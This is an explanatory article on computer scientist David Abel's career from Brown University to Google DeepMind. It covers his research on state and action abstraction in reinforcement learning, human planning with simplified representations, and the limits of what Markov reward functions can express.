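# David Abel: career and research, from Brown University to Google DeepMind

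## Who is David Abel, and how did he get from Brown to Google DeepMind?

David Abel is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and an honorary fellow of the University of Edinburgh. He works on the foundations of reinforcement learning (RL), the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error, usually guided by a numerical reward. His most decorated paper, from 2021, is about which tasks such a reward can express. It won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Before that he wrote a dissertation on abstraction, the ways an agent can simplify its picture of the world to plan and learn faster. More recently he has been trying to define words like "learning" and "agency". He has degrees in philosophy as well as computer science, and his research questions reflect that.

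### Carleton and Brown

Abel earned his BA in both subjects at Carleton College in Minnesota in 2013. His CV lists his thesis there, *Toward the Defense of Hypercomputation*, with an adviser from each department. Hypercomputation is the hypothetical computing of things that no ordinary computer could compute, however long it ran.

He then moved to Brown University, where he started out in research with the roboticist Stefanie Tellex. His 2015 master's thesis under Tellex was about learning to plan when actions have uncertain outcomes. His first papers, in 2014 and 2015, were about affordances, roughly the actions a situation makes available or useful. In the acknowledgements of *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Abel credits Tellex with teaching him how to read papers, give talks and frame a research question.

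That document is his doctoral dissertation, which he wrote under Michael Littman and submitted in April 2020. It proposes tests for a good abstraction and algorithms for finding one. Littman and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, had put forward the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. Abel assumes in the dissertation that the hypothesis is valid, but remarks that it deserves a more thorough philosophical treatment. Within a couple of years he was supplying part of that treatment, with Littman as a co-author.

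Along the way he earned an MA in philosophy (2019) under Joshua Schechter, with a thesis on bounded rationality, or how an agent ought to reason when its time, memory and information are limited. These limits also matter to his dissertation work on abstraction, because an agent with unlimited resources would have little use for abstraction. He reused parts of the philosophy thesis in the dissertation's background chapter.

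He also spent three summers away from Brown. In 2015 Fernando Diaz hosted him at Microsoft Research in New York, and the following year they published a workshop paper on exploration in RL with Alekh Agarwal, Akshay Krishnamurthy and Robert Schapire. In 2016 he visited Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, at the University of Oxford. That visit led to a paper with Evans, John Salvatier and Andreas Stuhlmüller on how a person can intervene in an RL agent's training regardless of the agent's internal design. The last visit, a 2019 internship at DeepMind in London, probably mattered most for his career. His host, Will Dabney, later served on his dissertation committee with Tellex, George Konidaris and Peter Stone. Abel joined DeepMind as a research scientist in 2020.

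Abel also taught a good deal at Brown. He began in 2014 as a teaching assistant on Tellex's artificial intelligence course, then moved to CS8, Littman's introduction to computer science for students from other fields. When Littman went on sabbatical, Abel ran CS8 alone, and 98.5% of the students who responded rated the class effective or very effective, according to Rujul Singh's department news item, *David Abel Wins A Presidential Award For Excellence In Teaching* (2019). The award goes to four graduate students a year across the university. Brown University Graduate School's *Doctoral Students Honored for Teaching Excellence* (2019) adds that he and two other students designed and ran a mentoring scheme pairing new doctoral students with senior ones. Abel was also one of two runners-up for the 2020 doctoral dissertation award given jointly by AAAI and ACM SIGAI, two professional bodies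 for AI research (Brown CS, 2022).

### DeepMind and Edinburgh

Abel has worked at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, ever since. His CV lists him as a research scientist from 2020, a senior research scientist from 2022 and a staff research scientist from 2025. His website still listed him as a "Senior Research Scientist" in December 2025. Because the CV gives a date for the promotion, the most likely explanation is that he hadn't updated the website. The website also lists Google DeepMind as his employer and places him on the Agency team, which Dabney leads.

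Since 2024 he has also been an honorary fellow in the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, where he works with the Autonomous Agents Research Group and helps supervise doctoral students. According to his teaching page, he and Michael Herrmann taught the university's reinforcement learning course in winter 2025; the class had about 200 students. That year the university gave him its Principal's Medal for service to the community. He has been on the editorial board of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* since 2020.

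### Collaborators

Nearly all of his papers are joint work, and his co-authors changed quite closely with his interests. ML Anthology's *Abel, David*, an index of his publications, lists twelve papers from 2016 to 2020. Littman co-wrote nine of them, most of which concern abstraction and planning, as well as the 2021 reward paper.

Mark Ho, who studies human cognition, also first worked with Abel on abstraction. He led a 2019 review with Abel on why abstraction is valuable and a 2022 paper in *Nature* on how people simplify a problem before planning. Between the two, he joined the work on reward, and he later co-wrote *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a critique of the field's habits. Doina Precup helped write two of the 2020 papers, one on combining different kinds of abstraction and one on affordances, and has since worked with Abel on reward, continual learning and agency.

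Among Abel's main conference papers, the 2021 reward paper was the first he wrote with Satinder Singh and Anna Harutyunyan. Dabney was also a co-author. He had already worked with Abel that year on a paper about an RL algorithm called Peng's Q(λ), and he later co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), which Michael Bowling and John D. Martin led. Singh worked on the 2023 definition of continual reinforcement learning, in which the best agents never stop learning, and Harutyunyan was the third author of *Three Dogmas*. André Barreto first wrote with Abel on a 2022 workshop paper about reward, then became a regular co-author on continual learning and agency. By 2025, Bowling, Barreto, Dabney, Harutyunyan, Precup and Singh were among the sixteen people credited on Abel's papers on agency.

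### Why he works on definitions

Abel described how he works in a 2025 interview with Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, at a conference in Dublin. He calls his subject "the science of agency". He usually starts from a philosophical question that seems important to him, then looks for definitions or axioms that make the question precise enough to prove something about. He takes from philosophy the idea that progress can mean slowly building up distinctions, puzzles and paradoxes. He uses mathematics and computer science to produce a theorem, algorithm or experiment that other people can check.

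Chauhan raised the worry that all this might be pedantry and that the field should get back to building algorithms. Abel answered that people had an intuitive notion of belief long before anyone could calculate with it. Probability formalized something close to that notion, which led to conclusions that introspection alone could never have reached. He sees Claude Shannon's theory of information the same way. Shannon defined entropy, a measure of how uncertain a message is before it arrives, and a great deal followed from that definition. Abel calls such definitions "trailheads", places to start that rule out some bad paths, though a researcher may well leave the trail later.

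The examples favor Abel's case because probability and entropy are definitions that worked out, and nobody keeps a list of the ones that didn't. Abel conceded part of this, telling Chauhan that researchers can become too absorbed in definitions and enter a "semantic spiral" that may lead to nothing. He also thinks the benefits tend to show only over a long period, which makes it hard to tell early on whether a given definition will prove useful.

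Abel offers a test for definitions, which he takes from *Proofs and Refutations* by the philosopher Imre Lakatos. A researcher picks a provisional definition and sees what follows from it. If the hoped-for results follow, the definition is probably on the right track, and if they don't, the researcher changes it. This seems the right standard for Abel's own definitions too. Shannon's entropy would pass easily, since it turned out to set the limit on how far a message can be compressed without loss. But Chauhan pointed out, and Abel agreed, that information theory treats every bit as equally valuable, though an intelligent agent may need only one bit of a very long message.

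Abel told TalkRL that when choosing problems he keeps going back to an essay by the biologist Uri Alon, which plots how hard a problem looks against how much one would learn by solving it. Hard problems that would teach little are ruled out. Among the rest, the choice between a safe small gain and a risky large one depends on circumstances, such as how soon the researcher has to apply for a new job. The next step is to find what Abel calls a sandbox, a way to start playing with the ideas and build intuition. In his dissertation, Abel describes the same preference more formally, as taking an important open question and studying it in the simplest setting where it is still open. For most of his work, that setting is the Markov decision process.

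### The basic model, in eleven squares

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an RL problem. Abel introduces it with an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, a grid four squares wide and three high with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is the goal, and the square just below it is a trap.

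The **states** are the eleven open squares the agent can occupy, one at a time. The **actions** are up, down, left and right. A transition function, T, gives the probability of landing in each state after a given action. In this grid, every move succeeds unless it would take the agent into the wall or off the edge, in which case the agent stays where it is. The **reward** is +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the trap and 0 for any other move. Reaching either the goal or the trap ends the episode, and the agent goes back to the start.

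A **policy**, π, specifies which action to take in each state. The **discount factor**, γ, is a number, usually below 1, that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future; here it is 0.99. The **value** of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts there and follows that policy, which gives a score for comparing policies.

One policy goes up twice and then right three times. Its first four moves earn nothing and the fifth earns 1. The first move's reward isn't discounted, so the fifth is discounted four times, and the value of the starting square is 0.99⁴, or about 0.961. A policy that goes right twice, up once and right again enters the trap on its fourth move, which gives −0.99³, or about −0.970. One that always goes left bumps into the edge forever and scores 0. With γ at 0.5, the first policy would still be the best of these,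 but the starting square would be worth only 0.0625 because the reward on the fifth move would be discounted much more heavily.

The same calculation works for every square. These are the values when the agent acts as well as possible:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.000 | goal (+1) |
| Middle row | 0.970 | wall | 0.990 | trap (−1) |
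| Bottom row | 0.961 (start) | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

The bottom right corner is only two squares from the goal, but the direct route runs through the trap. The best policy there goes left and around the trap, reaching the goal in four moves.

Each number in the table depends on its neighbour's. The top left square is worth 0.99 times the square to its right, because the agent earns nothing on the move and is then one step closer. The general rule, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, is:

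Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ Vπ(s′)]

The value of state s is the immediate reward R plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the actions the policy might take in s and the states that might follow, according to their probabilities. (The equation as printed in the dissertation leaves R outside the weighting by T, which must be a mistake.) The averaging makes no difference in a grid where moves always succeed. If each move instead works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, the square next to the goal is worth V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.99 × V, or about 0.998, and the value of the starting square drops from 0.961 to about 0.949.

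A program that is given T and R can compute the whole table without taking a step in the grid, which is called planning. An RL agent usually starts with neither. It has to learn by trying actions that "right" tends to move it right, and even that there is a goal.

The "Markov" in the name, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward, without the earlier history. In the example, an agent in the square to the left of the goal will get a reward of 1 by going right, whichever way it came. The assumption would fail if the goal rewarded only agents that had already visited the bottom right corner, since two agents on the same square could then get different rewards for the same move. Making "has visited the corner" part of the state fixes this. The dissertation mentions a more general fix,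 which includes the last several steps of history in the state. Both fixes make the problem bigger, so with the corner rule, each open square has to appear twice, once for agents that have visited the corner and once for agents that haven't.

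## What did his work at Brown show about abstraction and planning?

Doubling eleven squares adds little work, but many problems grow much faster. If a robot has to arrange ten objects and each can be in any of ten places, there are ten billion arrangements, and every extra object multiplies that number by ten. A planner that computes a value for every state soon can't finish in a practical amount of time. Abstraction reduces the number of states it has to consider.

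Abel opens his dissertation with a hiker in the woods. To get back to camp, the hiker could keep track of every cloud, bird and footstep, but it's enough to know which part of the woods they are in and whether they have crossed the bridge. Treating many situations as one is state abstraction. The hiker can also think in terms of "walk to the bridge" instead of single steps, which is action abstraction. The dissertation is about how an agent can find simplifications like these for itself.

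Abel wants an abstraction to be easy to find, to make planning or learning faster, and to let the agent reach a policy nearly as good as the best one. Any two of these are easy to achieve, but it is difficult to achieve all three at once. Leaving the problem unchanged takes no computation and keeps the best policy, but saves no time. Treating the whole world as a single state also takes no computation and makes planning instant, but the resulting policy is usually useless. An agent can merge all the states that share a best action without making its policy worse, but it has to solve the problem first to identify them. In *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, written a year before he finished at Brown, Abel (2019) said that no unifying theory yet met all three requirements, and he left open whether one could.

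### Merging similar states

One way to decide which states to merge is to compare their action values. The action value Q*(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Exact grouping merges two states only if they have the same value for every action, so the agent can do as well after merging as before. In an expanded version of an earlier paper, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) give the example of Upworld, a grid ten squares high and four wide where the agent is rewarded only for reaching the top row. All four squares in a row have the same action values, so the 40 states shrink to 10. A wider grid of the same height would also shrink to 10.

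Most problems aren't so neat. In the eleven-square grid, no two of the nine squares where the agent has a choice to make have the same four action values, so exact grouping can't merge any of them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, relaxed the test. Two states may share a group if their values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent then finds the best policy for the smaller problem and uses it in the original one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss in any state s is bounded:

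V*(s) − Vφ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here V* is the value of the best policy and Vφ is the value, in the original problem, of the policy that was best in the smaller one.

The proof starts with the error that merging introduces in an action's value, which is at most ε. Because values depend on later values, these errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). The agent may underrate the best action by that much and overrate another by the same amount, so it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from one bad choice. If it makes such a choice at every step, the discounted losses add up to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

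With γ at 0.95 and ε at 0.001, the agent can lose at most 0.8, which is a useful guarantee because no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), or 20. The bound rises to 8 when ε is 0.01 and to 20 when ε is 0.025. It rules nothing out once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is only 0.005 when γ is 0.99.

In the eleven-square grid, even a small ε can lead to a very bad plan. With γ at 0.99, the action values of the top left square and the one below it differ by at most 0.0195, so an ε of 0.02 allows the two to be merged. But the best move is right in the upper square and up in the lower one, and the merged state gets only one move. If the planner models the merged state as an equal average of the two squares, moving right appears to work half the time, because it succeeds from the upper square and hits the wall from the lower one. A few tries then seem to be enough, so the planner calculates a value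 of 0.9607 for going up from the start, slightly above the 0.9606 for going around the other way. In the real grid, the agent goes up one square and then walks into the wall forever, so the start is worth 0 instead of 0.961. This loss is still within the theorem's bound, which is 400 here.

Abel and colleagues saw a similar collapse in Taxi, a standard test problem where the agent picks up passengers and drops them off. Their version had 626 states, with γ at 0.95. As ε rose from 0.02 to 0.025, the number of states fell and the policy lost no value. Past 0.025, further merging made the value drop steeply. They attribute this to the task's goal, because an agent that has lost information it needs to finish the job earns nothing. Value declined smoothly in a random problem with 100 states and many nearly optimal policies.

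The bound was far too pessimistic for Taxi. At ε = 0.02 it allows a loss of up to 16, but the paper's chart of Taxi values only goes up to 0.5. The bound would have been informative for Taxi only if ε were below about 0.0006.

The experiments also don't test whether an abstraction is easy to find, because the researchers solved each problem first and then used the solution to merge states. The paper includes another test that doesn't require a solution because it compares the states' rewards and transitions directly, but its bound is much worse. For 626 states, with γ at 0.95 and ε at 0.001, the bound is about 9,500. Other researchers later found a mistake in the proof and tightened the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 20 in this case, but the resulting bound of about 475 is still far too loose.

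In 2018 Abel and his colleagues studied state abstraction for an agent that faces many tasks drawn from the same distribution. Abel reports that in this setting an agent can efficiently compute some abstractions that preserve near-optimal behaviour with high probability. Simple experiments suggested that these abstractions can also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. The next year his group used Shannon's information theory to treat state abstraction as compression, and presented an algorithm that approximates the best trade-off between a small model and a good policy.

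### Options

An option is a multi-step behaviour that the agent picks as if it were a single action. It consists of the states where it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when it ends. In Four Rooms, a standard grid of four rooms joined by doorways, one option might start anywhere in a room and end at a doorway.

Options can also hinder planning. If they replace the ordinary actions, the agent may no longer be able to carry out a good policy. If the agent keeps the ordinary actions too, it has more choices to search through at every step.

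In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (2020), Abel and five colleagues proved which combinations of state abstractions and options let an agent represent a near-optimal policy in any finite MDP. Each option belongs to one group of merged states. It can start anywhere in the group and ends when the agent leaves, but its actions can still depend on which of the original states the agent is in. Roughly, a combination works if every group has at least one option that is close to optimal there.

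Giving the merged state an option that goes up from the lower square and right from the upper one fixes the bad merger in the grid, so the agent again reaches the goal in five moves. Under mild assumptions, an agent can also stack such abstractions in layers and keep a similar guarantee. Good options would therefore preserve a good policy, but the guarantee doesn't provide a way to find them with little computation.

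### Why the best options are hard to find

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied that problem for value iteration in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*. This planning method starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves the guesses in repeated sweeps, using the latest values of neighbouring states. If all the guesses in the eleven-square grid start at zero, the value of the square next to the goal is correct after the first sweep, but the value of the starting square isn't correct until the fifth. With an option leading from the start to the goal, the starting square's value would be correct after one sweep.

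The researchers looked for the smallest set of options that brings the number of sweeps under a given limit, and for the set of a given size that needs the fewest sweeps. Each option has exactly one start state and one end state, and the planner is given a description of the option's results without having to compute it. Both problems are NP-hard, even when actions have no random effects.

The proof uses set cover, a problem already known to be hard, in which one has to pick as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Jinnai and colleagues build an MDP with a state for each element and a state for each set. An element's state leads to the states of the sets containing it, which are each two moves from the goal. An element is therefore three moves away, one too many if the limit is two sweeps. Adding an option from a set's state to the goal brings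 all of that set's elements within the limit. Choosing the fewest options then amounts to choosing the fewest sets, so a fast method for choosing options would also solve set cover quickly.

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the best options for every MDP in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It doesn't rule out fast methods for particular kinds of MDP, or fast methods that get close to the best answer. A planner can solve an MDP without options in time polynomial in the number of states, so finding the best options can be harder than planning without any.

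Jinnai and colleagues offer an approximation algorithm for each problem, with guarantees for MDPs without randomness:

| Goal | Algorithm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest options for a given limit on sweeps | A-MOMI | At most O(log n) times as many options as necessary, where n is the size of the input |
| Fewest sweeps with k options | A-MIMO | Within a factor of O(log* k) of the best |

The function log* counts how many times one must take the logarithm of a number to bring it down to 1 or less, and for any realistic k it is at most 5. For A-MOMI, they also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on log n by more than a constant factor unless P = NP. When actions have random effects, an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP implies that no fast algorithm can do much better than returning every candidate option.

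Both algorithms take more computation than solving the MDP, as the researchers admit, so they are no use for planning a single task. They are mainly useful as a benchmark for methods that need less computation. In an 11 × 11 version of Four Rooms, exhaustive search could find the best set of up to four options within ten minutes, while the approximation algorithms found sets of any size in a few minutes that were almost as good. An older rule of thumb, basing options on bottlenecks such as doorways, also came close to the best.

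### How people simplify a maze

Abel also helped to test whether people simplify problems in a similar way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, propose that people choose which parts of a problem to think about by weighing usefulness against mental effort. They call the chosen parts a construal. In a maze, it is the set of obstacles a person takes into account. The person plans as if the other obstacles weren't there, but then has to carry out the plan in the real maze. The score of a construal c is:

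VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

U(π_c) measures how well the resulting plan does in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the construal. Each step lowers U(π_c) by 1, so an obstacle is worth thinking about only if doing so saves more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The researchers had computed a plan for every possible construal, 128 per maze, to predict which obstacles people would notice. When the model's prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, people's awareness rating was on average 0.133 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

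People may not remember very well what they were aware of, so another experiment tested their recall of the obstacles themselves. It used mazes in which some obstacles mattered for planning but were far from the best path. Afterwards, 78 people saw two possible obstacles and said which one had been in the maze and how confident they were. The model predicted both accuracy and confidence. In another version, the obstacles stayed hidden until people pointed at them with the mouse, and the model predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

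To check whether people simply remember what they see or pass, the researchers showed 88 new people the same patterns for the same length of time but gave them an unrelated task. Another 80 followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. Accounting for both groups' answers only slightly reduced the model's coefficient for recall accuracy, from 0.648 to 0.58. The coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039, and the one for awareness from 0.175 to 0.054. All three remained statistically significant, but seeing and moving seem to explain much of what people report about their own awareness. The accuracy result is the best evidence that planning itself shapes what people remember.

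Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors. Some came from theories in which people search through possible moves and notice obstacles as a side effect. Others came from theories about how people represent places and subgoals, and the rest were simple distances, such as how far an obstacle was from the start or the path. On all nine measures, the model still helped to predict the answers when the researchers included the other ten predictors. Removing it worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

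The study doesn't explain how people find a good construal. Planning with all 128 and comparing the results is far more work than planning once with every obstacle, much as finding the best options can take longer than solving the MDP. The researchers say their procedure isn't meant to describe how people actually think. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) have since suggested an answer in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. In their model, a person starts to imagine a route, looks where it leads, and adds an object only when it turns up there. The model predicts well while tracking only a few objects, and it doesn't need to compare whole construals.

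### Abstraction since 2025

Abel has kept working on abstraction as a co-author. *Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions* (2025), led by Alper Ahmetoglu, connects state abstraction to an agent's skills, also called options. With Massimiliano Tamborski, Abel studied how an agent with limited memory should divide that memory between modelling the world and planning.

Raul Steleac, Mohan Sridharan and Abel extended options to teams of agents in *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025). A team's joint state combines the states of all its members, so the number of joint states multiplies with every agent added. The researchers compressed the joint state by describing the agents relative to a "Fermat state", the point where the team would be most closely aligned. They used this description to discover options for the whole team. In several benchmark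 domains, these options helped teams find better solutions to later tasks. The method assumes that the agents share what they observe, and a joint option can start only if every agent agrees to it.

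## What did he and his colleagues find that reward cannot express?

In his work on abstraction, Abel takes the reward as given and looks for more efficient ways to earn it. But someone has to choose the reward, and it isn't obvious that a suitable one always exists. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that one does, because it holds that all goals can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward. If that is right, anyone who built a perfect reward-maximiser could give it any goal.

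Abel's early work leaned towards this view. In 2016, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman argued in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* that RL is general enough for theorising about an ideal ethical agent. By 2024 he was less sure, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan listed the reward hypothesis as a dogma in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. In between, he worked on two papers about the hypothesis's limits.

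### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who chooses a task for a learning agent, Bob. She then writes a reward function, hoping that Bob will do the task by maximising reward. They ask whether she can always find a reward function that works.

Abel and his colleagues consider only Markov reward functions, the standard kind in RL, which don't depend on anything that happened before the current step. A reward that depended on the whole history would be hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

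Alice can describe her task in three ways. A set of acceptable policies, or SOAP, lists the good policies, and all others count as bad. An ordering of policies allows finer distinctions, such as great, good and terrible. An ordering of trajectories ranks fixed-length sequences of states and actions, so Alice can ask the agent to reach the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer subgoal within twenty.

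Defining a task by its best policy would be simpler but would make the question too easy, because Alice could give Bob a reward of 1 for each action that policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call this version of the problem "rather trivial". That definition also leaves out preferences among the other policies. In the eleven-square grid, Alice would much rather Bob bump into the edge forever than walk into the trap, though both are failures.

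A reward realises a SOAP if, from the start state, every good policy has a higher value than every bad one. In a stricter version, the good policies must also all have the same value.

### Two rooms, two doors

The most important counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose Bob walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red door and a green door that both lead to the other room. The two good policies use a different colour in each room, while the bad policies use the same colour in both.

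Bob starts in the left room. If a policy earns a reward of x in the left room and y in the right room, its value is x + γy + γ²x + …, or (x + γy)/(1 − γ²). Let γ be 0.5, and suppose Alice gives a reward of 3 for the red door on the left, 6 for the green door on the right and 0 for the others. The two good policies are then worth 8 and 0, and the bad policies are worth 4 each. Alice could increase the reward for the green door on the left, but that would raise the value of "always green" by the same amount.

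No other choice of rewards helps. Each of the four doors belongs to one good policy and one bad policy, so the two pairs always have the same total:

V(red, green) + V(green, red) = V(red, red) + V(green, green)

If both good policies were worth more than both bad ones, their total would have to be higher.

This calculation depends on where the doors lead, but Abel and colleagues show that no reward can express the task, whatever the transition rule or discount factor. They use the policy improvement theorem, a standard result that if a policy isn't the best, changing its action in some single state gives a policy at least as good from every state. Suppose a reward put both good policies above both bad ones. If one good policy were worth less than the other, some single change would raise its starting value or leave it the same, but any single change turns it into a bad policy, which should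 be worth less. If the good policies instead tied for best, both colours would be best choices in both rooms, so the bad policies would tie with them.

The two versions of "realise" give different answers for a slightly different task. Suppose Alice only wants Bob to use red in at least one room. A reward of 1 for every red door gives the three acceptable policies values of 2, 1.33 and 0.67, all above the 0 for "always green". But any reward that gives the three equal value also gives "always green" that value.

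The same reasoning applies to a more natural task, "always move in the same direction" in a grid. Four policies do this, one for each direction, and any two of them differ in every square. No Markov reward can rank all four above the policies that mix directions.

Another counterexample involves states that Bob never reaches. Abel described to TalkRL two policies that both behave perfectly, except that one would push a big red button in a state that neither ever reaches. Alice may prefer the safer policy, but the two have the same value because Bob receives no reward in a state he never reaches.

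Allowing the reward to depend on history solves the door problem. Alice can give Bob a reward of 1 whenever he uses a different colour from last time. The good policies are then worth 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and the bad ones 0. Adding the last colour to the state makes this reward Markov, just as recording a visit to the corner did in the grid. A history-dependent reward does not solve the red button problem, because two policies that produce the same history always get the same reward.

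### Finding a reward, or learning that there is none

Abel and colleagues' algorithm can determine whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment. It first calculates how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Since the rewards are the unknowns, requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming, a standard method, can solve a large set of these inequalities at once.

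For a SOAP, the algorithm requires the good policies to tie and to beat certain bad ones by at least ε, and it makes ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, the algorithm returns the reward. Otherwise it reports that none exists. It only has to compare the good policies with their neighbours, the bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. Any other bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes the best, and it must become one of these neighbours along the way, so it can't be worth more than that neighbour. The paper's bound on the number of neighbours leaves out the number of states, which must be a slip, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. In the door example, the neighbours are the two bad policies, and the equal totals force ε to be zero.

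The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of Alice's description of the task. That description is short for a SOAP with two good policies, but a full ordering must include every policy, and there are |A|^|S| policies for |A| actions and |S| states. The eleven-square grid has nine squares where Bob has a choice, so it has 4⁹, or 262,144, policies. With thirty states and three actions, there are about 206 trillion. The result also assumes that rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, deciding whether any reward function expresses a given ordering of policies is NP-hard.

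To see how common inexpressible tasks are, the researchers generated random SOAPs in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and ran the algorithm on 200 of them for each data point. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. More tasks were expressible when the good policies didn't have to tie, and fewer when the good policies differed more from one another.

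This doesn't show how often a real designer would have a task that reward cannot express, because people's tasks are rarely random pairs of policies. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies, and two policies picked at random have only a one in ten chance of differing in exactly one state. The policy improvement argument rules out all the other pairs, so no reward could have expressed most random pairs.

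The other experiment used the eleven-square grid with a 35% chance that each move slips sideways. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the trap, they had the agent move at right angles to the risky direction until a slip carried it onwards. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error, quickly found one of these policies using the computed reward. With the usual +1 and −1, it settled on a slightly different policy. Q-learning could therefore learn from the computed reward, but the comparison was bound to favour that reward, because the score measured closeness to the policies used to design it. The researchers acknowledge that neither reward is necessarily better.

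### Five axioms

The 2021 paper gives examples of inexpressible tasks but no general rule for recognising them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) give one in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, after interpreting two of the hypothesis's terms. They take a "goal" to be a preference between outcomes. An outcome is a history of observations and actions, or a gamble over several histories. They take "well thought of" to mean that ranking policies by reward gives the same order as ranking them by the preference. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, its outcomes are always preferred.

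The red button drops out at this stage, because policies that lead to identical histories must be equally good. For everything else, a Markov reward captures the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
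| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor that depends only on that step |

Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that they are exactly what is needed to represent preferences by expected utility. They are also enough for a reward that depends on history, since Alice can simply pay Bob the change in utility after each step. Temporal γ-indifference is the price of making the reward Markov. With u for utility, t for the added step, and A and B for the histories that follow it, the axiom amounts to:

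u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The discount γ(t) can vary from step to step but must lie between 0 and 1. The door task cannot be expressed under this rule. Let A be "green on the right" and B be "red on the right". Alice prefers A after red on the left, which requires u(A) to be greater than u(B), but she prefers B after green on the left, which requires u(A) to be less than u(B).

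### Do people have goals like these?

Abel told TalkRL that some people responded to the 2021 results by saying that nobody really cares about the inexpressible tasks. He thought there was "something fair about that", but still found it valuable to know that such tasks exist. Risk aversion is a much better answer to these critics than the doors or the red button, because many people would take a sure reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average.

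One way to model this is to value the square root of the total reward, which makes the sure thing worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can make this kind of adjustment in general if γ is at least 0.5. The square root still satisfies independence, so a history-dependent reward can express it.

Penalising variance is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1, and its score is the average total minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of what it received gives a total of 1 every time, which scores 1. So the best choice depends on the earlier reward. Bowling and colleagues attribute this to temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state.

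That would let a reward produce the best policy here, but the preference also breaks independence. A certain 2 scores higher than a certain 1, so independence requires an even chance of 2 or 1 to score higher than a certain 1 as well, but it scores lower. No reward can reproduce this ranking over all gambles, even with perfect memory. When Abel presented the axioms to a journal club in March 2026, he named independence as the axiom that risk sensitivity breaks, according to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, a write-up by the club's organiser, Hadi.

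Skalse and Abate also study goals that combine several rewards, such as safety and speed. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way as such a goal only if that reward is a weighted sum of the separate rewards. This rules out putting safety strictly first and using speed only to break ties. The theorem covers policies that act at random, which allow arbitrarily small trade-offs. But if Alice chooses among finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough weight on safety gives the same order as putting safety first.

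Another of their examples is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. In a known environment, Alice can penalise every state with no way back. But no single reward does this in every environment, because the reward would have to depend on what is possible there and not just on what happens. Skalse and Abate took results like these as a disproof of the reward hypothesis in an earlier workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The 2023 paper seems more accurate, since whether the hypothesis is false depends on which preferences count as goals.

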